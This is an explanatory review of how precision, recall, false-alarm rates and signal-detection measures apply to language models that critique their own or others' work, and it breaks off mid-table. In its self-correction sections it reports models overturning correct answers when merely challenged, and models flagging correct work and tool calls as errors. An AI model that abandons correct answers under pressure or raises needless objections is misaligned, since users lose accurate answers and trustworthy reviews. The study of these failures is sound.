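# Precision and recall of language-model error detection in self-critique and multi-agent debate

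## What do precision and recall mean when a model looks for errors?

In research on language models, error detection means reading a finished piece of work and deciding whether it contains a mistake. The work may be a solution to a mathematics problem, a plan, a computer program or a factual claim. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and one that looks for errors is called a critic. Organisations use critics because models produce work faster than people can check it. A critic can fail by passing work that contains an error or by flagging work that is correct. Precision and recall are the usual measures of how often each failure happens.

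In the solution to a word problem about lemon trees, one step multiplies 5 trees by 6 lemons a year by 10 years and gets 300. Human annotators had marked every step of this solution correct. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, gave solutions of this kind to Ministral-3-14B, an open-weight model, and asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect, the first faulty step and a short reason. The model's output also gave 300 as the product but wrongly flagged the step, on the ground that "the unit isolation is logically inconsistent".

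In self-critique, a model acts as the critic of its own output. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans in Blocksworld, a standard test domain for planning programs, then judge those plans and retry the ones it rejected. In multi-agent debate, two or more model instances exchange arguments, and the verdict comes from a judge, a vote or their own agreement. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) distinguish debates in which each debater has to persuade a judge of an assigned side from debates in which the debaters try to agree. All these methods produce a yes-or-no verdict about an item that either does or does not contain an error, so precision and recall are calculated the same way for each.

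### The four outcomes

| | Critic flags the item | Critic passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Item contains an error | hit | miss |
| Item is correct | false alarm | correct pass |

A "positive" here is an item that the critic flags as containing an error, so a false positive, or false alarm, is a correct item that it flags. Recall, R, is the share of real errors that the critic flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that contain an error.

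None of these numbers means much alone. A critic can get perfect recall by flagging everything, or a false-alarm rate of zero by flagging nothing. Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore treat the false-alarm rate and the detection rate on faulty solutions, taken together, as the minimum needed to interpret a change in false alarms.

Researchers differ on what counts as a hit. Mazaheri and Mazaheri count one whenever the model returns "incorrect" on a faulty solution, even if it points to the wrong step. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, are stricter. They had five models audit restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and also recorded whether the model's stated reason named the requirement that the recommendation violated, which it did in 98% of hits. Without such a check, a critic that flags nearly everything gets hits by accident.

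False alarms also depend on the labels. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's study, one author checked 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand and judged 41 to be wrong, 8 to be defensible but stricter than the annotators' reading, and 1 to be a probable mistake in the label. This is one person's judgement of one model's output, but it suggests that a measured false-alarm rate can include a fair number of arguable cases.

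### Why precision depends on how many errors there are

Recall looks only at faulty items and the false-alarm rate only at correct ones. Precision mixes the two groups, so it moves with the base rate π, the share of all checked items that really contain an error. Out of N items, πN are faulty and the critic flags πRN of them. The other (1 − π)N are correct and it flags (1 − π)FN of those. Dividing the real errors by everything flagged gives

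precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Suppose a critic with recall R = 0.80 and false-alarm rate F = 0.10 reads 1,000 statements, half of them wrong. It flags 400 of the 500 wrong statements and 50 of the 500 correct ones, so its precision is 400/450, or about 0.89. If only 5% of the statements are wrong, it flags 40 of the 50 wrong statements and 95 of the 950 correct ones, and its precision falls to 40/135, or about 0.30.

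The critic is the same in both cases. To reach a precision of 0.89 at the 5% base rate without losing recall, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% instead of 10%. Published studies often use test sets with equal numbers of faulty and correct items. Mazaheri and Mazaheri assembled 929 of each, although their main comparison used only 465 of the correct ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues gave every task one correct and one faulty recommendation. Equal numbers make R and F easy to estimate, but precision on such a set will be far higher than on material that is mostly correct.

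### Discrimination and threshold

A critic's recall can rise because it has become better at telling faulty work from correct work, or only because it has started flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that the critic has some amount of evidence of error for each item and flags the item if that amount is above a cut-off. Faulty items tend to produce more evidence than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap.

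Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, in units of their spread. The threshold, or criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. If both ranges are bell curves of equal width, a single pair of rates is enough to estimate both, with the formulas that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*:

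d′ = z(R) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(R) + z(F))

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it. For the critic in the example, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.12 and c is about +0.22. Because c is positive, the critic's threshold of evidence for flagging an item is somewhat higher than a neutral observer's. A d′ of zero would mean that the critic flagged faulty and correct items at the same rate.

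Discrimination can also be negative. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models could tell human from machine writing and found that their answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order. He argues that a bias towards one answer cannot cause this, because it shifts the cut-off equally for all texts, so the evidence behind the answers must itself be reversed.

Lowering the threshold from +0.22 to −0.22 while holding d′ constant raises recall from 0.80 to about 0.90 and the false-alarm rate from 0.10 to about 0.20. When half the statements are wrong, precision falls from 0.89 to 0.82, which many users would accept for the extra recall. When only 5% are wrong, the critic catches five more errors per 1,000 statements but raises 95 more false alarms, and precision falls from 0.30 to about 0.19.

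This trades one failure for the other without changing the critic's ability. A real improvement raises d′. To reach a recall of 0.90 with a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the critic would need a d′ of about 2.56.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not reveal the shift. When half the statements are wrong, the example critic is right 85% of the time at either threshold. Dong and colleagues found the same thing in real models, on the related task of deciding whether a request needs a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on each kind of case) of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most requests.

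Accuracy can also fall even when discrimination does not. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that it dropped from 0.80 to 0.70 when the recommendations came with longer accounts of the checking behind them. The drop came from a lower threshold, since discrimination (d′) was 2.42 before and 2.68 after.

The better threshold depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do. For the example critic, lowering the threshold from +0.22 to −0.22 when half the statements are wrong removes 50 misses and adds 50 false alarms per 1,000 statements, so the lower threshold is better if a miss is more harmful than a false alarm. At the 5% base rate, it is better only if a miss is more than 19 times as harmful. Chen, Zheng and colleagues made this comparison for their own models, using equal numbers of correct and flawed pieces of work. The longer accounts reduced the miss rate from 1.4% to zero but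 raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%, so the two results were equally good only if a miss was about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

These estimates are uncertain because the formulas assume two bell curves of equal width. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found unequal widths in all three models he tested on factual questions. He summarises the inequality as a slope, which is 1 when the widths match and was between 0.52 and 0.63 for the models tuned to follow instructions. If the example critic had a slope of 0.6, lowering its threshold until F reached 0.20 would raise recall only to about 0.87, and the formula would give a d′ of 1.95 instead of 2.12. That would look like a loss of discrimination, although only the threshold had moved. The size of the effect may well differ for critics, since they detect errors rather than answer factual questions, but a small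 change in d′ calculated from a single pair of rates is weak evidence that discrimination has changed.

c does not carry over from one test set to another either. Dong and colleagues point out that the estimate is relative to the test set's mix of examples when each item has only a right-or-wrong label. Comparing thresholds is safest when both conditions use the same items.

The term "conservative" can also be confusing. In signal detection, it describes an observer with a high c, who is reluctant to report a signal. For a critic the signal is an error, so, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri note, a conservative critic in this sense is lenient towards the work it checks, though many readers would expect it to be strict.

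### F1 and F2

Many papers fold precision and recall into a single score, the F-score:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

With β = 1 this is F1, which weights the two equally. A β above 1 gives recall more weight, and F2 is the version with β = 2. Chen, Niu and colleagues report F2 in their study of debate because they want to know above all whether the critic finds every error. Written in counts, the scores are easier to read:

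F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

F2 = 5 × hits / (5 × hits + 4 × misses + false alarms)

A miss therefore weighs four times as much as a false alarm in the denominator of F2. Correct passes appear in neither formula.

Both scores reward a critic for flagging freely, so they need a comparison with a critic that flags everything. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the base rate. Put those into the formula and

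F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

F2 = 5π / (4π + 1).

When half the items are wrong, flagging all of them without reading them gives an F1 of 0.67 and an F2 of 0.83. The example critic compares with this strategy as follows, at both thresholds and both base rates.

| Base rate | Critic | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | c = +0.22 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
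| 50% | c = −0.22 | 450 | 50 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 50% | flags everything | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 5% | c = +0.22 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 5% | c = −0.22 | 45 | 5 | 190 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 5% | flags everything | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

At the 50% base rate, the example critic at its original threshold has a slightly lower F2 than the critic that flags everything. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) gives the flag-everything score for any β and calls a system that scores below it ineffective. That seems too harsh here, because the example critic can do less harm despite its lower F2. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, its errors have a weighted total of 450 (100 misses at four each, plus 50 false alarms), compared with 500 for flagging everything.

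*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* also explains why. When two systems have the same total cost of errors, the F-score is higher for the one that flags more items, whether or not the flags are right. R and F are therefore worth checking before dismissing a critic whose F2 is below the flag-everything score. Scoring a little above it is only a small achievement.

The scores also move with the base rate. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) rewrites the formula in a way that makes the dependence visible. In the symbols used here,

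Fβ = (1 + β²)R / (R + β² + F(1 − π)/π).

The F-score formula multiplies the false-alarm rate by (1 − π)/π, which is 1 when half the items are wrong and 19 when 5% are. This is why the example critic's F2 falls from 0.82 to 0.60 even though R and F stay the same. F-scores from data sets with different base rates therefore don't show which set was harder or which critic was better.

### Papers that count acceptance as the positive case

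Papers differ on whether a flag or an accepted answer counts as the positive result. In *Theorist Toolbox*, a 2026 guide to using models in economic theory, a flag is positive, so "false positives" are needless objections to a proof, such as a demand for unnecessary generality, and "false negatives" are flaws that the checker misses. Many studies of verification instead call an accepted answer positive, which changes the meaning of every term.

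| Term when "accepted" is positive | Meaning when "flagged" is positive |
|---|---|
| true positive | correct pass |
| false positive | miss |
| true negative | hit |
| false negative | false alarm |
| recall | 1 − false-alarm rate |
| precision | share of passed items that are correct |

Switching which outcome counts as positive leaves discrimination unchanged and reverses only the sign of c. Precision has no simple conversion, because it describes the accepted answers in one case and the flagged answers in the other. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) count acceptance as positive because they want to know how reliable a model's answers become if it keeps trying until a verifier accepts one. Their measure of benefit, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of answers that were correct before any checking.

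At the 5% base rate, the example critic passes 865 statements, of which 855 are correct. Its precision is therefore 0.99 in their sense, compared with 0.30 in the sense used here. Its gain is about four percentage points at this base rate and about 32 points at the 50% base rate.

The Blocksworld results are easy to read backwards because Valmeekam and colleagues count a plan judged valid as a positive. They report 38 false positives among 45 invalid plans and 1 false negative among 55 valid ones. In terms of error detection, GPT-4 missed 38 of the 45 invalid plans and raised one false alarm. Its recall was 16%, its false-alarm rate 2% and its precision 7 out of 8. Its threshold for flagging an error was so high that it flagged only 8 of the 100 plans.

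The study's design exaggerates that result, though. Valmeekam and colleagues scored only the verdict on the final plan, and the loop stopped when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 rounds. Most of the plans it rejected earlier were therefore not counted, so the 38 misses are not a fair estimate of how often it would miss an error in a single reading.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports the opposite failure, with very high false negative rates in two of its test domains. These false negatives are correct answers that the model rejected, so they count as false alarms when the task is finding errors.

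Readers also need to check what a reported percentage is a share of. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a language model judging 500 mathematics answers produced 168 false positives and 81 false negatives, with acceptance again as the positive case. In the terms used here, it missed 168 errors and raised 81 false alarms. The paper reports these as 33.6% and 16.2%, but both are shares of all 500 answers, so they are not the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted and its false-alarm rate. To calculate R and F, a reader also needs the number of wrong answers among the 500.

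## How often do models flag correct work when they critique it alone?

Measured false-alarm rates for a single critic range from about 1% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the difficulty of the work and the wording of the request. The most direct measurements come from critics that read other models' work. For self-critique, researchers have more often counted how many correct answers a model abandons when asked to check them, which is easier to observe but is only indirect evidence of false alarms.

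### Critics reading other models' mathematics

Measuring false alarms requires solutions in which every step is correct, and a correct final answer does not guarantee that. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, therefore had people check every step. They collected solutions from twelve open-weight Qwen and Llama models to problems from four public test sets, ranging from the grade-school word problems of GSM8K to the olympiad-level problems of OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics used reference solutions to help them mark the first wrong step or declare every step correct. Three people read each solution, and up to two more joined them if they disagreed. The researchers kept a solution only if three people gave the same answer, which removed about 30% of the solutions.

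The annotators stopped at the first error because it is hard to label later steps as right or wrong. For example, a later step may reason validly from a wrong value of x.

The final set has 3,400 solutions, of which 1,179 contain no wrong step. A critic has to give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none, so any step number it gives for one of the 1,179 is a false alarm. If the labels had come from final answers alone, a critic that correctly objected to a wrong step in a solution with the right answer would also have appeared to raise a false alarm. The step labels therefore matter most on hard problems. In Omni-MATH, 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right final answer had a wrong step, compared with 3.5% in GSM8K.

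The rates below come from a single reading by each critic.

| Critic | False alarms, GSM8K | First error located, GSM8K | False alarms, OlympiadBench | First error located, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2.1% | 88.9% | 4.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 70.0% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 32.6% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.6% | 61.4% | 11.5% | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.1% | 66.2% | 10.0% | 30.9% |
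| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 36.7% | 94.4% | 19.1% |

The share of first errors located is lower than recall as defined here, because a critic that flags a faulty solution but points to the wrong step gets no credit. The false-alarm figures are 100% minus the accuracy on correct solutions. They are probably upper limits, since a reply that the scoring program could not read would presumably count as a false alarm too.

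Every critic in the table raised more false alarms and located fewer errors on harder problems. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate rose from 9% on grade-school problems to 42% on OlympiadBench. Because two-thirds of the OlympiadBench solutions contain an error, results there don't show how little use such a critic would be on mostly correct work. If only 5% of solutions were faulty and GPT-4o flagged all the faulty ones, a false-alarm rate of 41.6% would still limit its precision to about 0.11.

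Zheng and colleagues score each critic by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. They call this F1, though the usual F1 combines precision and recall. A critic that flags everything scores zero, which is an advantage, but the score doesn't show the balance between missed errors and false alarms. On OlympiadBench, GPT-4o scored 51.4 and Qwen2.5-72B 48.9, although GPT-4o flagged correct solutions almost four times as often.

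Of the two models trained to reason at length before answering, o1-mini located most errors and raised few false alarms, while QwQ-32B-Preview flagged two-thirds of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. QwQ looks better in the paper's main results because those use a majority vote over eight readings of each solution, which lowers its false-alarm rate on OlympiadBench to 45%.

A threshold chosen on easy problems can also work poorly on hard ones. The comparison included Skywork-PRM-1.5B, a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on GSM8K. With it, the model flagged 28.5% of correct GSM8K solutions but 74% of correct solutions on the harder OlympiadBench. Choosing a new threshold for OlympiadBench reduced that rate to 52.5%, and the model still located about 15% of first errors.

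These critics all date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so the figures are not estimates for current systems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also found high false-alarm rates in 2026, but on a very different task, restaurant audits.

### What self-correction does to right answers

In self-correction, a model answers a question, checks its own answer and then gives a final one. Doubts about this method go back at least to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues cite that paper and a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues for the view that models struggle to find and fix their own reasoning errors without outside feedback. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues take a more specific point from the 2023 paper. In real use,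 nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so the model is asked to check all of them and may change correct ones.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, separate the gains from the losses. Their confidence level, CL, is the probability that an answer is right after self-correction if it was right before. Their critique score, CS, is the probability that it is right afterwards if it was wrong before. If Acc is the accuracy of the first answers, then

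accuracy afterwards = Acc × CL + (1 − Acc) × CS.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, then reviews its answers, keeping 90% of the correct ones (a CL of 0.9) and correcting 20% of the wrong ones (a CS of 0.2). Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are correct at first, and the model makes 80 of them wrong. It corrects 40 of the 200 wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, even though the model is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a correct one wrong.

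Because of the base-rate problem, self-correction raises accuracy only if CS / (1 − CL) is greater than Acc / (1 − Acc). In the example, the first ratio is 2 and the second is 4, so accuracy falls. With the same CL and CS, a model that started at 50% accuracy would improve to 55%, and one that started at two-thirds would stay the same. The more accurate a model's first answers are, the more accurate its critiques must be to avoid lowering its accuracy.

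Yang and colleagues measured both quantities in eleven models. The table shows some of their results on GSM8K, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge), and BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions).

| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | CL | CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | GSM8K | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 44.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 93.6% | 92.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | GSM8K | 95.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% | 7.5% |
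| Deepseek-7B | MMLU | 47.8% | 47.9% | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | MMLU | 84.3% | 82.3% | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | BoolQ | 68.5% | 70.3% | 75.7% | 58.8% |

On these three tests, CL ranged from 75.7% to 99.9% and CS from 1.2% to 58.8%. GPT-4 Turbo corrected about half of its wrong MMLU answers and made fewer than one in eight of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy fell by two percentage points because it started with more than five right answers for every wrong one. Deepseek-7B changed almost none of its answers, so checking neither helped nor hurt its accuracy.

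CL and CS don't measure how often a model flags an answer as wrong, because the standard request in these experiments simply repeated the question and didn't require the model to label its first answer right or wrong. The model could treat a correct answer as possibly wrong, rework the problem and keep the answer, and CL would not reflect that false alarm. Its answer could also change merely because its output varies between runs. A low CS is also ambiguous, since the model may have missed the error or may have detected it and failed to find the right answer.

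Yes-or-no questions remove part of this ambiguity because they have only one other answer. On BoolQ, CS is the share of wrong answers that the model changed and 1 − CL is the share of right answers that it changed, so the two can stand in for recall and the false-alarm rate. Yang and colleagues tried three requests with Llama3-8B. The model changed 4% of its right answers and 9% of its wrong ones after a request that stressed confidence, 14% and 30% after a repeat of the question, and 45% and 62% after an instruction to look for errors.

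Under the bell-curve formulas, discrimination (d′) for the three requests is about 0.42, 0.55 and 0.43, while the threshold c falls from 1.6 to 0.8 to −0.1. The wording strongly affected how readily the model changed an answer but had very little effect on how well it told right answers from wrong ones. These estimates are rough because they treat a changed answer as a judgment that the original was wrong, and they pool questions of very different difficulty. The drop in accuracy is clearer. By the formula for CL and CS, asking the model to look for errors lowered its accuracy from 62.3% to about 57.5%.

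### When a changed answer is a false alarm

Zhang and colleagues report the highest losses. They asked nine models 3,270 BoolQ questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." All nine became less accurate. DeepSeek-R1 overturned 7.9% of its correct answers, GPT-4o 11.3%, o1-preview 13.2%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 34.0% and Llama-3.1-8B 58.8%.

The published accuracies also imply what share of its wrong answers each model changed. For o1-preview, that share was about 37%. About 36% of the answers it changed had been wrong, compared with 16% of all its first answers, so it did better than chance, but nearly two-thirds of the answers it changed had been right. Llama-3.1-8B changed about 67% of its wrong answers and 59% of its right ones. Wrong answers made up 33% of those it changed and 30% of all its answers, so it did little better than picking answers at random.

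Reading these percentages as false-alarm rates would be a mistake. Llama3-8B overturned 58% of its right answers in this experiment, but only 14% on the same question set when Yang and colleagues repeated the question, and 4% when they stressed confidence. The larger figure seems to measure the effect of being challenged more than any judgement about the answer. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They measured how far the model leaned towards the right or wrong answer at each internal layer, and found that "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." had very similar effects in Llama3-8B. Repeating the original question at the end of the challenge reduced the share of right answers that GPT-4o overturned from 11.3% to 6.0%, although it gave the model no new information about its answer.

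Some models also kept switching answers. Over ten rounds of the same challenge, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. A model that had firmly concluded its first answer was wrong would have changed it only once.

On longer tasks, a failed second attempt is even weaker evidence that the model flagged an error in correct work. Zhang and colleagues also gave models household chores in a text simulation called AlfWorld, then asked them to reflect and try again. On the second attempt, o1-mini failed 12 of the 13 chores (92.3%) that it had completed on the first, and GPT-4o failed 36 of 47. In one case, a model had put two pillows on a sofa one at a time, then tried to be more efficient by picking both up together, which the simulation does not allow. The second attempt failed, but the model may not have thought that its first attempt contained an error.

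The losses were smaller on other tasks. The three models tested overturned 9% to 20% of their right answers on questions that require combining several documents, and 15% to 28% on programming. All the experiments took place before 15 February 2025. The paper reports fewer overturned answers in manual checks of a later version of GPT-4o, but there were too few checks to give a rate.

### Correct tool calls mistaken for errors

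Critics also check actions, such as a model's requests to a calendar or an email program, known as tool calls. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a partly finished sequence of tool calls in which the last call was either correct or faulty. The model had to say what was wrong with the last call or, if it was correct, move on to the next one. Weaker models often treated a correct call as an error, which the paper calls over-reflection. A model that does this interrupts the task to fix a call that was already correct.

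We can't tell from the paper how often models flagged correct work. Its detection score, 78.7% for GPT-4o and 56.4% for LLaMA3-8B, combines correct and faulty calls, so a low score may come from false alarms, misses or both. The test also wasn't really self-critique, because GPT-4o simulated many of the errors and the model under test was shown them as earlier steps of its own task. The results therefore can't show how a model handles mistakes that came from its own reasoning.

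The results for faulty calls are easier to interpret. GPT-4o scored 97.7% for recognising calls to a tool that did not exist, but only 23.4% for recognising calls to a real tool that was wrong for the job. Claude 3.5 scored 10.2% on calls to the wrong tool. Huang and colleagues explain that these calls can still return a normal-looking result, whereas the other mistakes usually produce an error message. The models may therefore have found many of the errors by reading error messages.

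### A model's own labels and another model's critique

A comparison of self-critique with outside critique should use the same work for both. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. GPT-4o labeled pictures and texts, and then GPT-4o and five other models estimated the probability that each label was wrong. People would then recheck the labels rated most likely to be wrong. The table shows how many correct labels each method flagged.

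| Task | Labels | Random flagging | GPT-4o on its own labels | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (everyday images) | 50,000 | 4,866 | 2,805 | 2,692 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 9,852 | 6,395 | 6,087 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 8,143 | 704 | 594 | 514 |
| Emotion in tweets | 3,257 | 480 | 302 | 299 |
| Irony in tweets | 2,862 | 640 | 591 | 455 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology questions) | 940 | 198 | 123 | 113 |

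On CIFAR10, about half of the labels that GPT-4o flagged were correct. It flagged only about 6% of all the correct labels, but these made up about half of its flags because only about one label in nine was wrong. On irony detection, GPT-4o's self-critique was barely better than random flagging. About 61% of the labels it flagged were correct, compared with 66% for random flagging.

The best other model raised fewer false alarms on all six tasks, but the comparison favours it because it was chosen from five on the basis of the results. Lin and colleagues give figures for all five on the radiology questions. GPT-4o found 160 of its own roughly 283 wrong labels, while the others found between 149 and 170, and only one of them beat it. GPT-4o, at least, seems to have been little worse at telling correct work from incorrect work when the work was its own, except perhaps on irony and cars, where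 the best outside critic had a clear lead.

These counts cannot show whether GPT-4o was too harsh or too lenient towards itself. The number of flags was fixed in advance at about the number of wrong labels, so every false alarm took the place of a real error and precision was about equal to recall. The critics only had to rank the labels by suspicion, so if GPT-4o had lowered its estimate for all its own labels by the same amount, the ranking and the counts would not have changed.

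### Are self-critics too harsh?

The overturned answers suggest that models are too quick to flag correct work, as do the false alarms in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, but other results suggest that models are too lenient. In the Blocksworld experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 approved most of its invalid final plans. Yang and colleagues found that most models were much better at keeping right answers than at repairing wrong ones. This looks more like leniency, although the models may have noticed some of the errors and been unable to fix them.

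A critic that is poor at telling correct work from faulty work can flag much of the correct work and still miss real errors or fail to locate them. On OlympiadBench, Llama-3.1-8B flagged up to 94% of the correct solutions but located the first error in only 19% of the faulty ones. GPT-4o flagged 42% of the correct solutions and located the first error in 46% of the faulty ones. Making such a critic more lenient would reduce its false alarms, but it would find even fewer errors.

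How often a model flags correct work may depend more on the model and the prompt than on whose work it is. Llama-3.1-8B was among the models that most often flagged other models' correct solutions, and it also overturned more of its own right answers than any other model that Zhang and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-72B rarely flagged other models' correct solutions and overturned almost none of its own right answers on GSM8K. This comparison is suggestive at best, because solving a problem again is a different task from judging a finished solution.

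A proper test would have one critic judge its own solutions and other models' solutions to the same problems, with no limit on the number of flags and separate results for correct and faulty work. The ProcessBench data would allow a version of this test, because they record which model wrote each solution and several of those models also served as critics. But Zheng and colleagues report each critic's results for all the solution-writing models combined. Separating the results by model would leave small samples, since Qwen2.5-72B wrote only 38 of the 339 correct OlympiadBench solutions.

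## What makes a critic flag more or less without seeing better?

A critic's threshold for flagging errors can change even when the work it checks stays the same. Yang and colleagues found that a change of wording made Llama3-8B revise many more of its answers, both right and wrong. Five studies from 2026 looked at other influences: the worker's account of its own checking, a demand for explanations and repairs, earlier exchanges in the same conversation, and the kind of message that contains the claim. In the three that measured both recall and false alarms, false alarms changed more, partly because recall was already high.

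### The worker's account of its own checking

Systems that work in several steps often give an answer with a description of how they reached and checked it. In the restaurant audits of Chen, Zheng and colleagues, a confident description made some critics reject more correct work, rather than miss errors as one might expect.

One of their 19 tasks asks for the best French restaurant in Nashville that suits a small budget and has good food and service. The critic sees four restaurants with their price levels, seven extracts from customer reviews and a recommendation. The correct recommendation is Le Sel. The faulty one is Chateau West, which is too expensive, and a customer complains in one of the extracts about an $80 meal there. Every faulty recommendation breaks exactly one requirement, and the critic can always see the review that reveals the problem.

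The researchers varied the account of checking that came with each recommendation and whether the review extracts named the restaurant they described. The recommendation came with no account, a short summary, a longer account that went through each requirement, or a still longer one with an added claim that one particular requirement had been re-examined. For a faulty recommendation, this was the requirement it broke, so the claim was false. Five models judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable verdicts.

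The critics caught between 99.3% and 100% of the faulty recommendations at every level of detail. The false-alarm rate rose steeply in the three open-weight models.

| Model | Unnamed reviews, no account | Unnamed reviews, longest account | Named reviews, no account | Named reviews, longest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
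| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

With unnamed reviews and the longest account, Qwen3-Next-80B rejected almost every recommendation. If only 5% of the recommendations were faulty, its precision would be about 0.05, hardly better than flagging every item. Its stated confidence was nearly the same whether it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100 on average) or rightly accepted one (94.9). Gemma-3-27B reported less confidence in its wrong rejections (75.6) than in its correct acceptances (91.3).

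The missing names explain much of the problem. If a review complains about an $80 meal without naming the restaurant, a critic checking a recommendation of Le Sel cannot rule out that the meal was at Le Sel. Two language models sorted the reasons given for all 934 false alarms, and two people checked a sample of 103. When the reviews had no names, about 60% of the reasons were that the critic could not tell which restaurant a review described. This reason disappeared when the names were present. A careful person might also refuse to approve a recommendation on such evidence, so I hesitate to call all of these false alarms bad judgement.

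Adding the names reduced false alarms by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three models when they read the longest account, but the false-alarm rate still rose as the accounts became more detailed. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the critic treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that it was met. In most of the others, the critic drew the wrong conclusion from real evidence.

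It is less clear why a more detailed account should make a critic more demanding. Chen, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a critic has more to doubt when the account includes claims of more checking. They rule out length as the whole explanation because false alarms stopped rising between the two longest accounts. But the longest account also includes the strongest claim of checking, so the plateau counts against their explanation too.

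The near-perfect recall also calls for caution, even though the critics nearly always named the requirement that was actually broken. With unnamed reviews, a critic could object to the price whichever restaurant the assistant had recommended, and the objection would count as correct only for Chateau West. The errors were also easy to find, so the experiment could not show whether a detailed account helps or hinders a critic when an error is hard to find.

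High recall also makes discrimination hard to estimate. In the pooled results d′ stayed roughly stable, but for Qwen3-Next-80B the published rates and thresholds imply that it fell from about 2.2 to about 0.7. This drop may not reflect a real loss of discrimination, because the model seems to have caught every faulty recommendation in both conditions. Recall could not rise above 100%, so any extra false alarms lowered the calculated d′.

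Two closed models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, reacted much less. With unnamed reviews, their false-alarm rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, respectively. Chen, Zheng and colleagues cannot tell why, because both models differ from the other three in developer, access to their weights, and probably size and training. The study may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's increase with unnamed reviews extends slightly above 22 points, the estimated increase for MiniMax-M2.5.

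### Asking for an explanation and a repair

Asking a critic for fuller feedback can also lower its threshold for flagging errors. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short programs and asked whether each program met a written requirement. There were more than 700 requirements, each with one correct program and one buggy one. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no, another asked for a brief explanation after the verdict, and the fullest asked for a verdict and then, if the verdict was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

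Jin and Chen count acceptance as the positive result, so their false negatives are false alarms in this report. The table gives the false-alarm rates on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of Python exercises.

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with explanation | HumanEval, with explanation and repair | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with explanation | MBPP, with explanation and repair |
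|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
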